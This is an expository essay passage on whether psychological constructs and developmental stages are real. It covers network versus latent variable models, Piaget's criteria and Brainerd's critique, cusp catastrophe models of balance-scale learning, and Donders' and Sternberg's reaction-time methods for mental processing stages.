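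Network models apply a similar idea to mental disorders. On the usual view, depression is a latent variable that causes insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration. In a network model, insomnia makes people tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and worrying about work then keeps them awake. Depression is the name for the whole network. If this is right, treating the insomnia might relieve the other symptoms too, whereas on the usual view it would not treat their cause.

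Researchers usually estimate such a network from partial correlations, which measure how closely two symptoms are related after allowing for all the others. But a common cause also produces partial correlations. If we measure only three tasks in the two-group example, the partial correlation between each pair is

(0.64 − 0.64²)/(1 − 0.64²) ≈ 0.39

A researcher would draw a link between every pair of tasks, although no task affects another. The links would disappear if she could also control for each child's group, but she cannot observe the group.

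### Recent attempts to tell them apart

*Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) concludes that there is no clear statistical boundary between network models and traditional latent variable models. Recent work has not settled which is right, but the choice between them still affects how researchers interpret a test. On the usual view, the answers to a questionnaire are effects of the construct, whereas on the network view, the things the questionnaire asks about are parts of the construct. A test is then reliable if its parts are strongly connected, so that each is easy to predict from its neighbours.

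A factor model can even be rewritten without any factors. Molenaar called this the Houdini transformation, and *The Houdini Transformation: True, but Illusory* (Bentler and Molenaar, 2012) confirms that it works for a general latent variable model. The rewritten model contains only observed variables and residual errors, but residual errors are unobserved too. As with Craig's theorem, being able to remove a term from a theory does not show that the term refers to nothing.

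Data on children have also been inconclusive. *Validation of an Adaptive Assessment of Executive Functions* (2025) examines tests of executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour, such as working memory and resisting impulses. It interprets the results as supporting "a hierarchical or mutualistic structure". In a hierarchical structure, a general ability underlies the specific ones, whereas in a mutualistic structure the specific abilities are directly connected. The researchers favour the mutualistic structure, but they estimate its connections from partial correlations, which a general ability could also produce.

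Computer scientists have developed methods that search data for hidden causes, but many of these methods assume that such causes exist. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) explains that recent work typically treats measured variables as effects of latent ones and assumes that the measured variables do not influence one another directly. Its examples include personality questionnaires. Such a method may discover how many latent causes there are if the assumption is true, but it cannot show that questionnaire answers have a latent cause.

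Following people over time should help more. If abilities support one another, a child with a good vocabulary should later improve faster at reasoning than a child who reasons equally well but knows fewer words. Van der Maas and colleagues also point out that mutualism predicts weak correlations between early and adult scores, because an advantage in one ability takes time to spread to the others. Test scores from the first three years of life are almost uncorrelated with scores at 18, whereas scores from age 11 onwards correlate highly with them. This fits mutualism, but it would also happen if there were a general ability that tests for babies measure badly.

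The most direct test would be to change one ability and see whether the others change too. Suppose a psychologist teaches a child only to conserve number. If understanding number helps children understand liquid, the child should later do better on the water task. If a hidden stage causes both answers and the lesson leaves that stage unchanged, the child should do no better on it. But this test would face Eronen's problem of fat-handed interventions, which change more than their target. If the child improved on both tasks, a stage theorist could say that the lesson had moved her into the next stage.

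## What evidence could show that developmental stages are real?

Piaget believed that his stages were real divisions in development, not convenient cuts in a continuous process. In 1960 he listed five criteria for showing this: invariant sequence, cognitive structure, integration, consolidation and equilibration. In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) argued that only equilibration could provide good evidence of stages, and that the data went against it. Several of the psychologists whose replies were printed with the article agreed that Piaget's theory was in trouble but thought Brainerd had given the wrong reasons.

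### What Piaget's criteria predict

Invariant sequence means that children everywhere acquire abilities in the same order, though not always at the same age. In Piaget's example from geometry, children in New Guinea might understand distances and angles much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but both groups should first understand simpler spatial relations, such as whether one thing is inside another.

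Integration means that the abilities of one stage become parts of the abilities of the next. For example, a child who conserves water must already know that objects still exist when she cannot see them. In practice, this also predicts an order, because children must acquire the parts before the whole. Consolidation means that each stage completes some abilities and prepares for others. Piaget never spelled out what this predicts, but some psychologists thought it implied a fixed order within a stage, with children conserving the amount of clay before its weight, for example.

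Cognitive structure means that each stage has its own organised system of mental operations. In one of Piaget's examples from the formal operational stage, a snail moves along a board while the board moves along a table. We can leave both movements alone (I), reverse the snail (N), reverse the board (R) or reverse both (C). These four operations form a mathematical group. For instance, N followed by R gives C, and N followed by N gives I. Piaget reported that children do not solve problems about the snail's total movement until adolescence. He argued that this was because younger children lack the group of four operations.

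Brainerd replied that the group describes the problem, and that a description of a problem need not match anything in a child's mind. He also found the same group in a task that children solve years earlier, number conservation, where an experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows. Thomas Berndt, a psychologist at Yale, answered that a child does not need all four operations to conserve number, because she can imagine pushing the longer row back together. This seems right, but it also supports Brainerd's first point, because it means we cannot work out from the task alone which operations a child uses.

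Equilibration means that each stage is a fairly stable state that eventually breaks down and is replaced by a more stable one. If development works this way, children should acquire a stage's abilities in a burst and then change little until the next stage begins.

### Measurement sequences

Children learn to add before they learn to multiply. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so Brainerd thought that no child could multiply without being able to add. If a child passed a multiplication test but failed an addition test, we would conclude that one of the tests was faulty. Brainerd called this kind of order a measurement sequence, a series in which each task consists of the previous one plus something more. We need to explain how children learn each skill, but not why they learn addition first.

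Brainerd gave another example to show that a universal order need not come from biological maturation. Nobody learns to differentiate polynomials before learning to multiply, yet people learn both from teachers. He thought that many of Piaget's sequences were similar. For example, a child first learns to match the objects in two rows one to one, and later understands that the rows still match when someone spreads one out. The steps come in this order because she could not understand the second without being able to do the first.

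Brainerd's critics replied that it is easy to mistake a fact for a truth of logic. Berndt pointed out that a child who memorised her multiplication tables might multiply before she could add. Brainerd had claimed that conserving amount and then weight is a measurement sequence, meaning that logic guarantees its order. Ellen Markman responded with a theory on which children would conserve weight first, because they can check their beliefs about weight with a scale, while a measuring cup is useful only to someone who already believes that pouring leaves the amount unchanged. She admitted that the theory was false, since children conserve amount first. But it does not contradict itself, so psychologists had to discover the order from evidence.

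John Flavell rejected Brainerd's explanation that weight comes later in the sequence because the weight test requires children to understand a pan balance. He expected to find the same order among children who could all use scales well. He also suspected that if weight had come first, someone would have found a proof that it had to come first.

Kurt Fischer had evidence that the obvious analysis of a task can be wrong. His laboratory correctly predicted that preschool children would manage a pretend story with three independent dolls before one with only two. In another experiment, children mastered a classification task at almost the same time as a second task that included all of the first and more.

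These replies show that psychologists have to investigate most sequences before dismissing them. But even a universal order that nobody could have predicted would be weak evidence of stages. The neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne compared Brainerd's sequences to height, since every child reaches four feet before five. He meant that we can learn a lot by measuring a sequence even when its order is obvious. His example also shows that growth can have a fixed order without stages.

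### Spurts

Brainerd would have accepted spurts as evidence for stages. If many abilities appeared abruptly at the same age, after a period of little change, a change in the children or in their surroundings had probably caused them all. For example, hormones cause the growth spurt at puberty, and starting school causes a spurt in arithmetic. Psychologists could reasonably infer such a cause before identifying it, but they would still have to show that it was the set of operations Piaget described.

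Piaget's collaborator Bärbel Inhelder suggested that concrete operations are absent before the age of five or six and nearly all present by eight. Brainerd concluded from the data that children acquire these abilities gradually, with no clear boundary at either end of the stage. Some children can put objects in order of size while they are supposedly still preoperational. Children conserve number and length fairly early, liquid and clay later, and area much later. Many do not understand until the age of formal operations that a bunch of flowers cannot contain more roses than flowers.

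Smooth averages can conceal abrupt changes in individual children. Suppose every child switches overnight from failing the water task to passing it, but at different ages between five and eight. The proportion who pass would rise smoothly over those three years. David Klahr, a psychologist at Carnegie-Mellon, added that whether a change looks abrupt depends on how often we measure it. A change that takes a month will look sudden to a psychologist who tests children once a year.

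Brainerd's argument is stronger against a sudden change in many abilities at once than against a sudden change in one. If a child conserves number at six and area at ten, more frequent testing will not show that the two abilities developed at the same time.

### Synchrony

A stage that produces many abilities should produce them at roughly the same time. Psychologists often tested this by giving several tasks to children of different ages and correlating their scores. In his reply to Brainerd, Fischer explained why this is a poor test. His group had found a correlation of 0.88 between two- to seven-year-olds' skill at classifying objects and their shoe size, both of which increase with age. Most of the correlations psychologists had offered as evidence that abilities develop together were much lower.

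Age can produce this result, as it did for foot size and reading. If skill and shoe size each correlated about 0.94 with age, and had nothing else in common, they would correlate about 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88 with each other. Researchers could run a better test by checking whether a child who is early on one task for her age is also early on the others, or by following individual children to see when they master each task. Fischer reported that synchrony is rare when judged by stricter standards than an ordinary correlation.

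Piaget's followers could still appeal to horizontal décalage, the unevenness within a stage. Markman thought this made the theory almost impossible to test. If psychologists developed a good test of mental operations and found that some children conserve water without having them, this should count against Piaget. But his defenders could reply that the operations appear later on one kind of task than on another, and Markman found no clear criterion for when this reply was justified.

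She also pointed out that Piaget had turned a prediction into a definition. He had claimed that children cannot conserve liquid until they can take account of both the height and the width of a glass. Later he wrote that some children who give the right answer show only "pseudoconservation", because they fail when he asks them to pour equal amounts into a wide glass and a narrow one. If real conservation is defined to include passing the pouring test, no observation could reveal a child who really conserves but fails it.

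Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who worked in Geneva, replied that researchers there were learning more about décalage. They had found that children conserve one form of volume at about eight, when they also conserve weight, rather than only at twelve. This finding narrows the gap between weight and volume, but it also shows how much that gap depends on the choice of test. To answer Markman, a stage theorist would have to choose the tests in advance and say how large a gap would count against the theory.

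### Catastrophe theory

A gradual cause can have an abrupt effect, as when steadily heated water starts to boil. Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that René Thom developed, describes how such jumps happen. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) used it in *Stagewise Cognitive Development* to work out what psychologists should observe if children jump from one stage to the next.

Their model, called the cusp, has a behaviour x, such as a child's performance on conservation tasks, and two control variables, a and b, which change gradually. For given values of a and b, the behaviour settles at a value that satisfies

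x³ − bx − a = 0

We can picture the behaviour as a ball in a landscape whose height at x is x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. The left side of the equation is the slope of this landscape, so the equation's solutions are the points where the ground is level. The ball can rest at the bottom of a valley but not on top of a hill.

Let b = 3 and start with a = −3. There is one valley, at about x = −2.1. As a rises past −2, a second valley appears at a higher value of x, but the ball stays in the first. When a = 0, the valleys are at about −1.7 and 1.7, with a hill between them. When a reaches 2, the first valley, now at x = −1, disappears and the ball rolls to x = 2, so a tiny change in a causes a large change in behaviour.

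If a now falls, the ball stays in the upper valley past a = 2, until that valley disappears at a = −2 and the ball drops from x = 1 to x = −2. For values of a between −2 and 2, the behaviour therefore depends on its history, which is called hysteresis.

The other control variable, b, determines whether x jumps at all. When b = 0, the equation becomes x³ = a, and x rises continuously, most steeply near a = 0. When b = 0.75, x jumps at a = 0.25, but only from −0.5 to 1. Fischer and his colleagues had found that spurts are clearest when test conditions help children perform at their best. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested that such conditions might act like a higher value of b.

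The mathematician Christopher Zeeman had applied the cusp to a dog that is both frightened and angry. A frightened dog has to become very angry before it attacks, but once it attacks it may continue after its anger has subsided. Critics complained that Zeeman and his followers produced many attractive models like this without testing them properly. To avoid this mistake, Van der Maas and Molenaar drew on eight signs of a jump that the physicist Robert Gilmore had derived from the mathematics.

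| Sign | What it would mean for children |
|---|---|
| Bimodality | Scores cluster at a high value and a low one |
| Inaccessibility | Children do not settle at intermediate scores |
| Sudden jump | A small change in a control variable greatly changes the score |
| Hysteresis | The jumps up and down occur at different values of the control variable |
| Divergence | Children who start almost alike end up with very different scores |
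| Divergence of linear response | A little training has a large effect on a child who is close to a jump |
| Critical slowing down | A child close to a jump takes longer to settle after a disturbance |
| Anomalous variance | A child's answers vary more near the jump |

### Looking for a jump in conservation

The previous section compared two groups with a continuum but left open whether real scores on many conservation tasks have a gap in the middle. Van der Maas and Molenaar pointed to data that Peter Bentler published in 1970. He gave a conservation test to 560 children aged four to eight, and most of them scored either high or low. Bentler thought this counted against Piaget, who also described a transitional group, which should have produced a third cluster. Van der Maas and Molenaar replied that transition is not a stable state, so children in it should not form a cluster.

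Their interpretation fits the theory better than Bentler's, but a gap does not prove that children jump between stages, since rapid continuous growth would also leave few children in the middle. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledged this and argued that psychologists should look for several signs together. For example, rapid growth alone would not produce hysteresis.

There was already some evidence of anomalous variance. In 1969 Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill had reanalysed data on conservation and found that children in the middle of the transition gave less consistent answers. In 1986 Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied children's gestures as well as their words. Some children talked about the height of a container while their gestures showed its width, and these children learned more from training than children whose words and gestures matched. Gestures are still behaviour,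 but they are not the answers the psychologist wants to explain, so they give partly independent evidence of what a child is thinking.

Training studies are hard to interpret without a sign of which children are close to a jump. If training helps only those children, its average effect depends on how many of them are in the sample. A low score before training does not identify them, because a child can fail every task and still be close to a jump.

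Hysteresis is difficult to test for conservation because nobody knows what the control variables are. Age would not work, because an experimenter cannot make a child younger and see whether she jumps back. Short-term memory is one possibility, but experimenters cannot easily raise and lower it by small amounts. They needed a task with a variable they could gradually increase and decrease.

### The balance scale

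In the balance-scale task, a child sees weights on pegs at different distances from the centre and predicts which side will go down. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. With Rule I, they consider only the weights. With Rule II, they also consider distance, but only when the weights are equal. With Rule III, they always consider both, and guess when weight and distance point to different sides. With Rule IV, they multiply weight by distance and compare the results. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes these rules as a series of changing beliefs.

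Suppose a balance scale has three weights on the second peg on the left and three on the fourth peg on the right. A child using Rule I says the scale will balance, because the weights are equal. A child using Rule II correctly says that the right side will go down. The two rules give the same answers whenever the weights differ, so telling which rule a child uses requires problems with equal weights at different distances.

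Siegler had to decide how many of a child's answers must fit a rule before the child counts as using it. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) criticises such a criterion as arbitrary and uses a latent class model to test how many rules the data require and what they are. One of its data sets contains answers from 484 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades.

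In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas then tested whether children jump from Rule I to Rule II. They gave a paper-and-pencil version of the task to 314 children aged six to ten, and an adapted version to another 302 children of the same ages. They looked for five of Gilmore's signs, and clearly observed bimodality, an inaccessible region, sudden jumps and hysteresis, but not divergence. They concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous.

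An experimenter could test for hysteresis on this task by keeping the weights equal and moving those on one side outwards, one peg at a time. A child who has been saying "balance" may suddenly start to say that the farther side will go down. The experimenter then moves the weights back in. If the child keeps saying this even at distances where she previously said "balance", her answers show hysteresis.

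### Can gradual learning produce the same signs?

Schapiro and McClelland challenged this conclusion with a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. The network moved from Rule I to Rule II behaviour and reproduced the signs that Jansen and van der Maas had found. In her thesis on the model, Schapiro explains that she added random variation to an earlier network and let it adapt to its own answers during the test. This adaptation could produce hysteresis, because a network that has just answered "the farther side goes down" may become more likely to repeat that answer, even as the difference in distance shrinks.

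Schapiro argued that most children gradually become more sensitive to distance, and that the change from Rule I to Rule II is typically continuous. She acknowledged that a few children changed more than her model did. If she is right, the four signs do not prove a discontinuity, because a continuous process can also produce them. Both sides agree that something underneath changes gradually, since the cusp model's control variables also change gradually. They disagree about whether the child's attention to distance jumps when this underlying change reaches a certain point.

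Other researchers continued to describe development on this task as a series of steps. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003) starts from the observation that children have periods of fairly stable, rule-like behaviour with short transitions between them. A computer model can show how this pattern might arise, but several different models have produced similar patterns. To choose between them, psychologists need predictions that differ from model to model, such as how an individual child's answers will change from one week to the next.

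If children do jump from Rule I to Rule II, this would be a stage in understanding balance scales, but it would not show that they enter a general stage of thinking at the same time. Van der Maas and Molenaar accepted this limit in 1992, saying that a catastrophe model should describe a single transition.

Children who give the same correct answers can also differ in what they understand. Karmiloff-Smith reported that seven-year-olds can learn to balance a scale with an off-centre support by multiplying weight by distance. But when the experimenter asks them to add two more weights, they put an identical weight on each end, as if the scale were symmetrical. Twelve-year-olds do not make this mistake. A psychologist who looked only at the earlier answers would have put both groups in the same stage.

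### Overlapping strategies

Siegler himself came to think that development resembles a series of overlapping waves more than a staircase: a child has several strategies at once and gradually changes how often she uses each. A child adding 3 and 9 may count from one today, count up from 9 tomorrow, and remember the answer the day after. As she gets older, she remembers more and counts less, without changing from one stage to the next on any particular day.

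The two theories make different predictions about a child who is given many similar problems. If she has a 50 per cent chance of considering distance on each problem, and answers correctly whenever she does, she will get between one and four of five equal-weight problems right about 94 per cent of the time. If many children did this, their scores would fill the middle of the range. Jansen and van der Maas found a gap there, which suggests that most of the children they tested were not mixing Rules I and II evenly.

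On Siegler's view, variable answers should be common throughout childhood. The cusp model also predicts them near a jump, so variable answers alone would not favour Siegler. Both theories could also be right about different tasks. Children can usefully choose between several ways of adding small numbers, but a child who has noticed that distance matters on a balance scale may have little reason to keep ignoring it.

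### Brain growth

Brainerd thought George Coghill had found an independent measurement of stages in salamander embryos in the 1920s. Coghill described five stages in the development of swimming, from a first muscular contraction to coiling and then swimming, and linked them to changes in the embryo's nervous system. An anatomist can observe those changes without watching the embryo move. An embryo's stage of neural development is therefore a real explanation of why it bends when touched.

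Herman Epstein, a biologist at Brandeis University, claimed to have found something similar in people. In his reply to Brainerd, he reported that the brain grows in spurts, first at three to ten months and then at two to four years, six to eight, ten to twelve or thirteen, and fourteen to sixteen or seventeen. Since the later spurts involve no new cells, he attributed them to increasingly complex connections. The spurts at two, six and ten begin at about the same ages as Piaget's last three stages. Piaget had no stage to match the spurt at fourteen, but Epstein cited recent proposals for a fifth stage.

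He also cited a study of six- to eleven-year-olds with IQs of about 160, some of whom performed on intelligence tests like much older teenagers. None showed formal operations until close to age eleven. This is evidence that something other than general intelligence limits performance on Piaget's tasks, but it does not show that brain growth sets the limit, because older children have also had more years of experience and schooling.

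Kathleen Gibson, an anatomist at the University of Texas, gave reasons to doubt Epstein in the same set of replies. By six months of age, nearly every area of the human cortex contains some myelin, the fatty covering that speeds up nerve signals. It continues to build up until puberty or later, and anatomists had found no sudden change in the tissue after infancy. Gibson concluded that mental abilities should also grow gradually. She thought Brainerd was wrong to suggest that development in spurts is more likely than gradual development to have a biological cause.

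Later tests gave little support to Epstein's spurts. In 1983 Robert McCall and colleagues examined repeated measurements of children's heads and mental performance and did not find the matching spurts he had described. By then, Epstein and the educator Conrad Toepfer had relied on the uncertain evidence for these spurts to recommend that schools avoid introducing difficult new kinds of thinking to children of about twelve to fourteen, whose brains were supposedly growing slowly.

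Measurements of the brain's electrical activity revived the idea of spurts. Van der Maas and Molenaar cited several studies from 1987 onwards and considered their evidence strong. But even if the brain does change in spurts, Fischer's correlation with shoe size shows why matching averages by age can mislead. It would be more convincing to find that, among children of the same age, those whose brains change early also change early in how they perform on Piaget's tasks. Psychologists would then need to find out whether the brain change contributes to the new ability, results from it, or merely happens at the same time.

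### Kohlberg's moral stages

Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to moral reasoning. He asked people, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and assigned each person to one of six stages based on the reasons they gave. People at the lowest stage appeal to punishment, those in the middle to relationships or social order, and those at the highest to universal principles.

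Brainerd suspected that developmental stages were mainly a metaphor. Kohlberg's theory of moral development did not predict how a person at a given stage would behave, or that most people would reach all six stages. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues later found that boys they had followed for about twenty years moved through the stages in order, with few reversals. Following the same boys gives better evidence about sequence than comparing children of different ages. But the psychologists inferred each boy's stage from the reasons he gave, so the stage could not independently explain why he gave them.

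### Scoring the task instead of the child

The psychologist Michael Commons tried to give stages a firmer basis with the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which assigns a level to a task without reference to anyone's performance. A task is one level higher than others if it requires a person to coordinate two or more of them in a specific way. For example, working out 4 + 5 and then 3 × 4 involves two separate tasks, while working out 3 × (4 + 5) requires adding before multiplying. Ignoring the brackets gives 17 instead of 27. An analyst can therefore classify the combined task as more complex before any children attempt it.

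The model avoids one kind of circularity because a task's level does not depend on how many children fail it. It can therefore predict which tasks children will find harder, and the prediction could be wrong. But the model gives an independent measure of tasks, not of children. A psychologist still determines a child's stage from the tasks the child can do, so "she failed because she is at a lower stage" still needs other evidence.

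Brainerd's point about measurement sequences also applies here. If a complex task contains simpler ones by definition, we should expect children to master the simpler ones first, whether or not they develop in stages. A riskier prediction is that tasks at the same level will be about equally difficult, with a clear gap in difficulty between one level and the next. We would not expect such gaps if children developed steadily.

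Theo Dawson, working with Commons, Fischer and Mark Wilson, looked for a similar pattern in moral reasoning. Their 2005 paper *The Shape of Development* analysed interviews with 747 people aged 5 to 86. The researchers scored how complex each person's reasoning was, using levels that apply to any subject, unlike Kohlberg's stages, which are about morality. They found six levels, and a pattern that suggested spurts and plateaus. Such a pattern supports stages more directly than a fixed order does. However, the scoring system sorts reasoning into separate levels, which could make development look more step-like than it is. The researchers also judged complexity from what people said, so they had no independent measurement of a mental state.

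### What developmental psychologists now accept

Few developmental psychologists now defend Piaget's stages in their original form. In 1978, Flavell predicted that broad stages would become less important and that psychologists would look for shorter sequences within particular subjects. In 1984, Fischer and Bullock stated that children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined. Children change gradually, progress at different rates in different areas, and do not all develop in the same way. By then, many researchers, including Kohlberg and Colby, had abandoned the strong theory.

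Fischer and Bullock partly accepted the idea of stages. They thought there was evidence for four large reorganisations of thinking during the school years, beginning at about ages 4, 6–7, 10–12 and 14–16. At about 4, for example, children start to relate two ideas to each other, such as their own view of an object and someone else's. Fischer and Bullock called these reorganisations levels, and expected them to affect many abilities but not all.

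They admitted that researchers had seldom said how large a change must be to count as a new level. A child who learns to add can do something new, but nobody would call that a new stage of development. They recommended two tests that had worked well with infants. One was to look for a spurt on a continuous scale. The other was to look for a temporary drop in the stability of children's performance across a group of tasks, as one would expect if their thinking were being reorganised.

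Researchers now often study how abilities affect one another rather than which stage a child has reached. For example, the 2025 study of executive functions described in the previous section compares a general ability with a network of connected abilities. Neither possibility requires children to pass through distinct stages.

The remaining evidence for stages is strongest for limited changes, such as the one from Rule I to Rule II, and even these can also be explained as gradual. This matters in schools because, as Brainerd noted, some curricula based on Piaget advised teachers never to teach anything beyond a child's current stage. If a girl fails the water task, her teacher has reason to expect that she will find some related tasks difficult, but should not conclude that she cannot learn them yet.

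## Have hidden stages of mental processing been measured apart from behaviour?

Piaget's stages last for years. Psychologists also use the word "stage" for mental steps that take a fraction of a second, such as recognising a red traffic light and choosing to brake. Reaction time, from the appearance of a stimulus to the start of the response, is easy to measure, but it is the total for all the steps. For a long time, psychologists had to infer the separate steps from the same reaction times that they wanted to explain. Recordings of brain activity have since given them a second source of evidence.

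### Donders's subtraction method

Many scientists once assumed that mental operations take no time, according to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*. In the early 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) and his student De Jaager tried to time them with three tasks. In the simple task, the person presses a button when a light comes on. In the choice task, any of several lights may come on, and each has its own button. What psychologists now call a go/no-go task also uses several lights, but the person responds to only one of them.

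Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds (ms) on the simple task, 240 ms on the go/no-go task and 290 ms on the choice task. Hanover College's *Reaction Time* describes two subtractions that give the time spent identifying the light and selecting a button. Unlike the simple task, the go/no-go task requires the person to identify the light, so identification took 240 − 200 = 40 ms. The choice task also requires them to select a button, so selection took 290 − 240 = 50 ms.

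Donders published *The speed of mental processes* in 1868. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, people in his experiments took 67 ms longer when their response depended on which side of the body they felt a stimulus, and 154 ms longer when it depended on whether a light was red or white.

These subtractions are valid only if a step can be added without altering the others, an assumption that the psychologist Saul Sternberg later called pure insertion. This may well be false, because someone doing the simple task can get her finger ready before the light comes on, so the simple task may shorten the movement as well as omit the choice. Sanders notes in *Reaction Processes* that nobody seriously tested Donders's hypothesis until the 1960s.

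Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, describes two tests of pure insertion by Howard Egeth and his colleagues. In both, people classified letters in a choice task and a go/no-go task. In the first experiment, which also varied whether the letters were upside down, the go/no-go task was faster but the pattern of results was otherwise much the same, as pure insertion predicts. In the second, which used a different kind of classification, the two tasks gave very different patterns. Pure insertion therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others, and Pachella pointed out that there is no way to know in advance whether it will hold. He also objected that a psychologist must know what the stages are before designing a task that leaves one out.

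### Searching memory

Sternberg's best-known experiments compared a series of tasks, each adding one more step of the same kind. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), he showed eight students lists of one to six digits, displaying each digit for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the list ended, a warning signal appeared, followed by a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it had not. They made mistakes on only 1.3 per cent of trials, although Sternberg had excluded three other students who made too many.

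Each extra digit in the list added 37.9 ms to the average reaction time, which followed the line

reaction time = 397.2 + 37.9s

where s is the number of digits. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for 120 test trials, and each digit in the list added 38.3 ms. A straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the average times in both experiments.

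Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 26 comparisons a second. This is about four times as fast as people can silently say digits, so they are probably not just reciting the list. The 397.2 ms covers everything that does not depend on the list's length, including seeing the digit and moving the lever.

He also concluded that people search the whole list even after they find a match. If they stopped at the match, a list of s digits would take an average of (s + 1)/2 comparisons when the digit was in the list and s comparisons when it was not. For a list of six, that is 3.5 comparisons and six. The line for "yes" answers would then be about half as steep as the line for "no" answers. For lists of two to six digits, the lines were almost equally steep. Sternberg suggested that an exhaustive search could be efficient if stopping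 to check for a match takes longer than making another comparison.

Pachella noted that the straight line also supports pure insertion, the assumption that a stage can be added without changing the others. Each extra digit adds one comparison. If adding a comparison altered the rest of the task, response time would probably not rise by the same amount each time.

But people might make all the comparisons at once. Sternberg showed that his reaction times increased too steeply for this if the comparisons do not affect one another. They could, however, slow one another down by sharing a fixed amount of mental capacity. With six digits, each comparison would get a sixth of the capacity and take six times as long, so all six would finish after 6 × 38 = 228 ms, the same time as six comparisons made one after another. Critics have also proposed other mechanisms that could produce the same reaction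 times, although Sternberg continued to defend serial scanning for experiments like his original ones.

### The additive-factors method

*The discovery of processing stages* (Sternberg, 1969) introduced a more general method that does not require removing a stage. The experimenter makes two changes to a task, first separately and then together. Suppose people take 400 ms to respond to a clear digit after memorising a short list. Blurring the digit adds 50 ms, and lengthening the list adds 80 ms. How long do people take when the experimenter does both?

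| | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 480 ms |
| Blurred digit | 450 ms | 530 ms, if the changes affect separate stages |

If blurring slows only the stage that identifies the digit, and a longer list slows only the stage that searches memory, the total should rise by 50 + 80 = 130 ms. If people take 560 ms instead, the two changes probably both affect at least one stage. For example, the identification stage might pass on a poor copy of the blurred digit, which would slow each comparison. Blurring would then add more time when the list is longer.

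The method therefore assumes that a stage always finishes its work, so its result is equally good however long it took. It also relies on time having a meaningful scale. Pachella contrasted reaction time with the percentage of correct answers, which is only a stand-in for something else, such as how much a person has learned. Psychologists could replace the percentage with its logarithm, which might create or remove an interaction between two changes. They have no similar reason to replace milliseconds.

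Stages found this way, like Piaget's, are known only from behaviour. But the explanation is not circular, because the first three times in the table predict the fourth, and the prediction could be wrong by any amount. Few tests of Piaget's theory were as precise.

### Stages that overlap

An increase of exactly 130 ms would still not prove that one stage ends before the next begins. In 1979 James McClelland proposed the cascade model, in which all the processes work at once. Each process passes on partial results continuously, and the person responds when the output of the last process is strong enough. A simple version is

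daᵢ/dt = (aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ)/τᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of process i, aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the process before it (or the stimulus, for the first process), and τᵢ measures how slowly process i responds to its input.

Suppose there are three processes, with τ equal to 40, 30 and 200 ms, and the person responds when the last output reaches 90 per cent of its final level. The equations give a reaction time of 538 ms. Slowing the first process by raising its τ to 95 ms adds 80 ms, and slowing the second by raising its τ to 68 ms adds 50 ms. Slowing both adds 129 ms, which is 1 ms less than the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter could not detect that difference and would conclude that the changes affect separate stages.

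In McClelland's model, one process does not wait for another to finish. He found that changes to the speeds of different processes should still have additive effects, while changes to the speed of the same process tend to interact. The additive-factors method may therefore be a good way to separate processes even if it cannot show that they happen one after another.

*Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity* extends this result to many other models with overlapping stages, and suggests looking at more than average times. One possibility is the variance of a person's times. If the durations of separate stages vary independently from trial to trial, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, so the two changes should have additive effects on the variance too. In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg used averages and variances from four experiments to compare stage models with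 a cascade model and with a model in which people use one of two processes on each trial. Such comparisons can rule out more alternatives, but they still use only reaction times.

### Looking for stages in brain recordings

Pachella thought that duration was the only property of a mental event that psychologists could study directly while it happened. Electroencephalography (EEG) lets them also study voltages recorded from electrodes on the scalp. EEG signals are noisy, so researchers usually average them over many trials. Averaging works badly for events in the middle of a task. If someone remembers a word after 400 ms on one trial and 700 ms on another, averaging blurs the signal.

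*The Discovery of Processing Stages* (Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), named after Sternberg's paper, described a way to find such events on individual trials. Twenty people memorised 32 pairs of words, such as "flame–cape", and then decided whether pairs on a screen were ones they had learned. Some pairs were the learned ones, some combined learned words in new ways, and others consisted of new words. Some words had appeared in two of the learned pairs, which slows recognition. Average reaction times ranged from 702 ms for pairs of new words to 1,342 ms for new combinations of words that had each appeared in two pairs.

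Anderson and colleagues assumed that each important mental event adds a 50 ms peak to the EEG, with its own pattern across the scalp. After the peak, the signal returns to random variation around zero until the next event. Each peak marks the start of a new stage, so five peaks divide a trial into six stages. The researchers knew neither the patterns nor when the events happened, so they couldn't use one to find the other.

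They solved this problem with a hidden semi-Markov model, which resembles a latent class model in which each trial passes through the classes in a fixed order and each stage has its own distribution of durations. There are about 31 million ways to place five non-overlapping peaks in a 1.04-second trial sampled every 10 ms. The computer evaluates all of them efficiently and finds the scalp patterns and typical durations that make the recordings most probable.

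The first three stages took about the same time for every kind of word pair, while the fourth and fifth varied. Anderson and colleagues interpreted the fourth as retrieving a pair from memory and the fifth as deciding whether it matched the pair on the screen. They based these interpretations on ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that Anderson and others had already used to explain this task. The model's stage durations correlated 0.992 with those from the EEG.

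This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had used the reaction times to set some of the model's values and had shortened its usual time for seeing a word from 85 to 45 ms to match the speed of early processing. The stage durations estimated from the EEG also have to add up to the reaction time on each trial, so if one kind of pair takes longer, at least one stage must be longer. The EEG does add new information about which stage that is, which the reaction time alone can't determine.

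### Sternberg's task again

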